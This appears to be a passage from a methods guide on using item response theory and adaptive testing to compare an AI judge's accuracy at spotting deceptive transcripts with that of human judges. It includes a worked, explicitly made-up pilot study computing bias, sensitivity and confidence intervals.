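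Very easy tests also measure the most able models imprecisely. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on one benchmark, but their IRT ability estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. For a model with an ability of 6, an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1 provides only about a hundredth of the information that an equally discriminating item of difficulty 6 would. Much of the spread near the top could be noise, so the estimates need standard errors.

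The model of judges' answers has no floor, but estimating sensitivity still takes many transcripts because sensitivity is a difference between two rates. For an unbiased judge near chance, the standard error of δ is about 0.52 with 60 balanced transcripts and 0.40 with 100.

### Adaptive item selection

After each answer, an adaptive test updates the judge's estimated ability and uses the information formula to select the unused item that is most informative at that ability. When Bulut replayed past results this way, ability estimates from 25 adaptively chosen tasks correlated at 0.98 with those from all 500, compared with 0.95 for 25 random tasks.

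The advantage of adaptive item selection shrinks as tests get longer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied eight safety benchmarks. On three of them, ten adaptively selected items estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random items. With 50 items, random selection did as well as adaptive selection or better on five of the eight.

Adaptive selection is risky when items work differently for models than for people. *Comparison of two Bayesian methods to detect mode effects* makes a similar point about moving paper questionnaires to adaptive computer tests, where wrong item values affect both which questions people get and how the software scores them. Suppose that a tenth of the transcripts come with a decisive log, and that models find those transcripts two logits easier than people of equal ability do. If the test selects transcripts at random, this raises a model's estimated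 ability by about 0.2 logits. But these transcripts also discriminate sharply among people, because some people read logs and others don't, so adaptive software might draw 40% of the test from them. The model's estimate would then rise by about 0.8 logits, and the reported standard error would not reflect this bias.

Response bias can make an adaptive test's ability estimate depend on the first few transcripts. When difficulty is estimated from human judgments, lies are harder than truths, with average Rasch difficulties of 0.10 and −0.46 logits. If difficulty has a standard deviation of 0.4 within each label, about 96% of the items harder than 0.6 logits are lies, and about 97% of those easier than −1 are truths. Suppose that an AI judge calls almost everything deceptive and the test scores only correctness. If the test begins with a few lies, the judge gets them right, receives harder items,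 which are mostly lies, and keeps succeeding. If it begins with truths, the judge gets them wrong, receives easier items, which are mostly truths, and keeps failing. To prevent this, the evaluator should select lies and truths separately, in equal numbers.

For most deception tests there is little reason to take these risks. People differ so little in skill that the same items are best for nearly all of them, and an AI judge can usually read every transcript cheaply.

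### From pilot data to a reported difference

A made-up study has 100 transcripts, half of them deceptive. Two hundred adults from the target population each judge 15 lies and 15 truths, which gives 60 judgements per transcript. One AI judge reads all 100 transcripts five times with the same prompt.

1. **Check the data.** The evaluator confirms each label against the sender's instructions or log, and makes sure that people and the AI judge had the same evidence and knew the same base rate. If the people who finished differ from the target population, their answers need weighting.

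2. **Calculate the raw rates.** People call 50% of lies and 40% of truths deceptive, so they are right 55% of the time. The AI judge's rates are 74% and 30%, for an accuracy of 72%. The evaluator also checks how far the five runs agree. Here they correlate at 0.8.

3. **Fit the model to people alone.** The average person has β = −0.20 and δ = 0.41. (These figures come straight from the raw rates, and a full fit would give a slightly larger δ because it allows for differences between judges and items.) The checks are whether the software converged, whether pairs of items remain correlated, and whether data simulated from the fit, with the same cells left empty, lead back to the same values.

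4. **Score the AI judge with the item values fixed.** Its average answers across the five runs enter as fractions and give β = 0.10 and δ = 1.89. The evaluator rereads the transcripts on which its answers depart most from the prediction, in case it is using a giveaway. A concurrent fit should produce similar results.

5. **Subtract.** The AI judge leads by 17 percentage points in accuracy and by 1.49 logits in sensitivity. Its bias differs from people's by only 0.30 logits, so suspicion explains little of the lead. If the lead disappears when the evaluator removes one scenario or one kind of evidence, the report should say so.

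6. **Calculate the interval.** The right interval depends on the claim. If the claim covers only these 100 transcripts, the errors come from the sampling of people and the variation between runs, and the 95% interval is about 15 to 19 points. For new transcripts of the same kind, the evaluator also has to allow for the choice of transcripts. Suppose that the gap between the AI judge's success rate and people's varies across transcripts with a standard deviation of 40 points. The standard error is then 40/√100 = 4 points, and the interval is 9 to 25. The corresponding interval for sensitivity is about 0.7 to 2.3 logits.

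A bootstrap can do the last calculation without these formulas. It repeatedly draws people and transcripts with replacement, keeping the five runs of each transcript together, and repeats steps 3 to 5 for each draw. Treating all 500 AI answers and 6,000 human answers as independent would give an interval of 13 to 21 points, which is too wide for the first claim and too narrow for the second.

The evaluator could then report that this AI judge, with this prompt, judged 72% of the transcripts correctly, compared with 55% for adults from the stated population, a lead of 17 points (95% interval 9 to 25 for similar transcripts). The report should give the hit and false alarm rates beside that figure.
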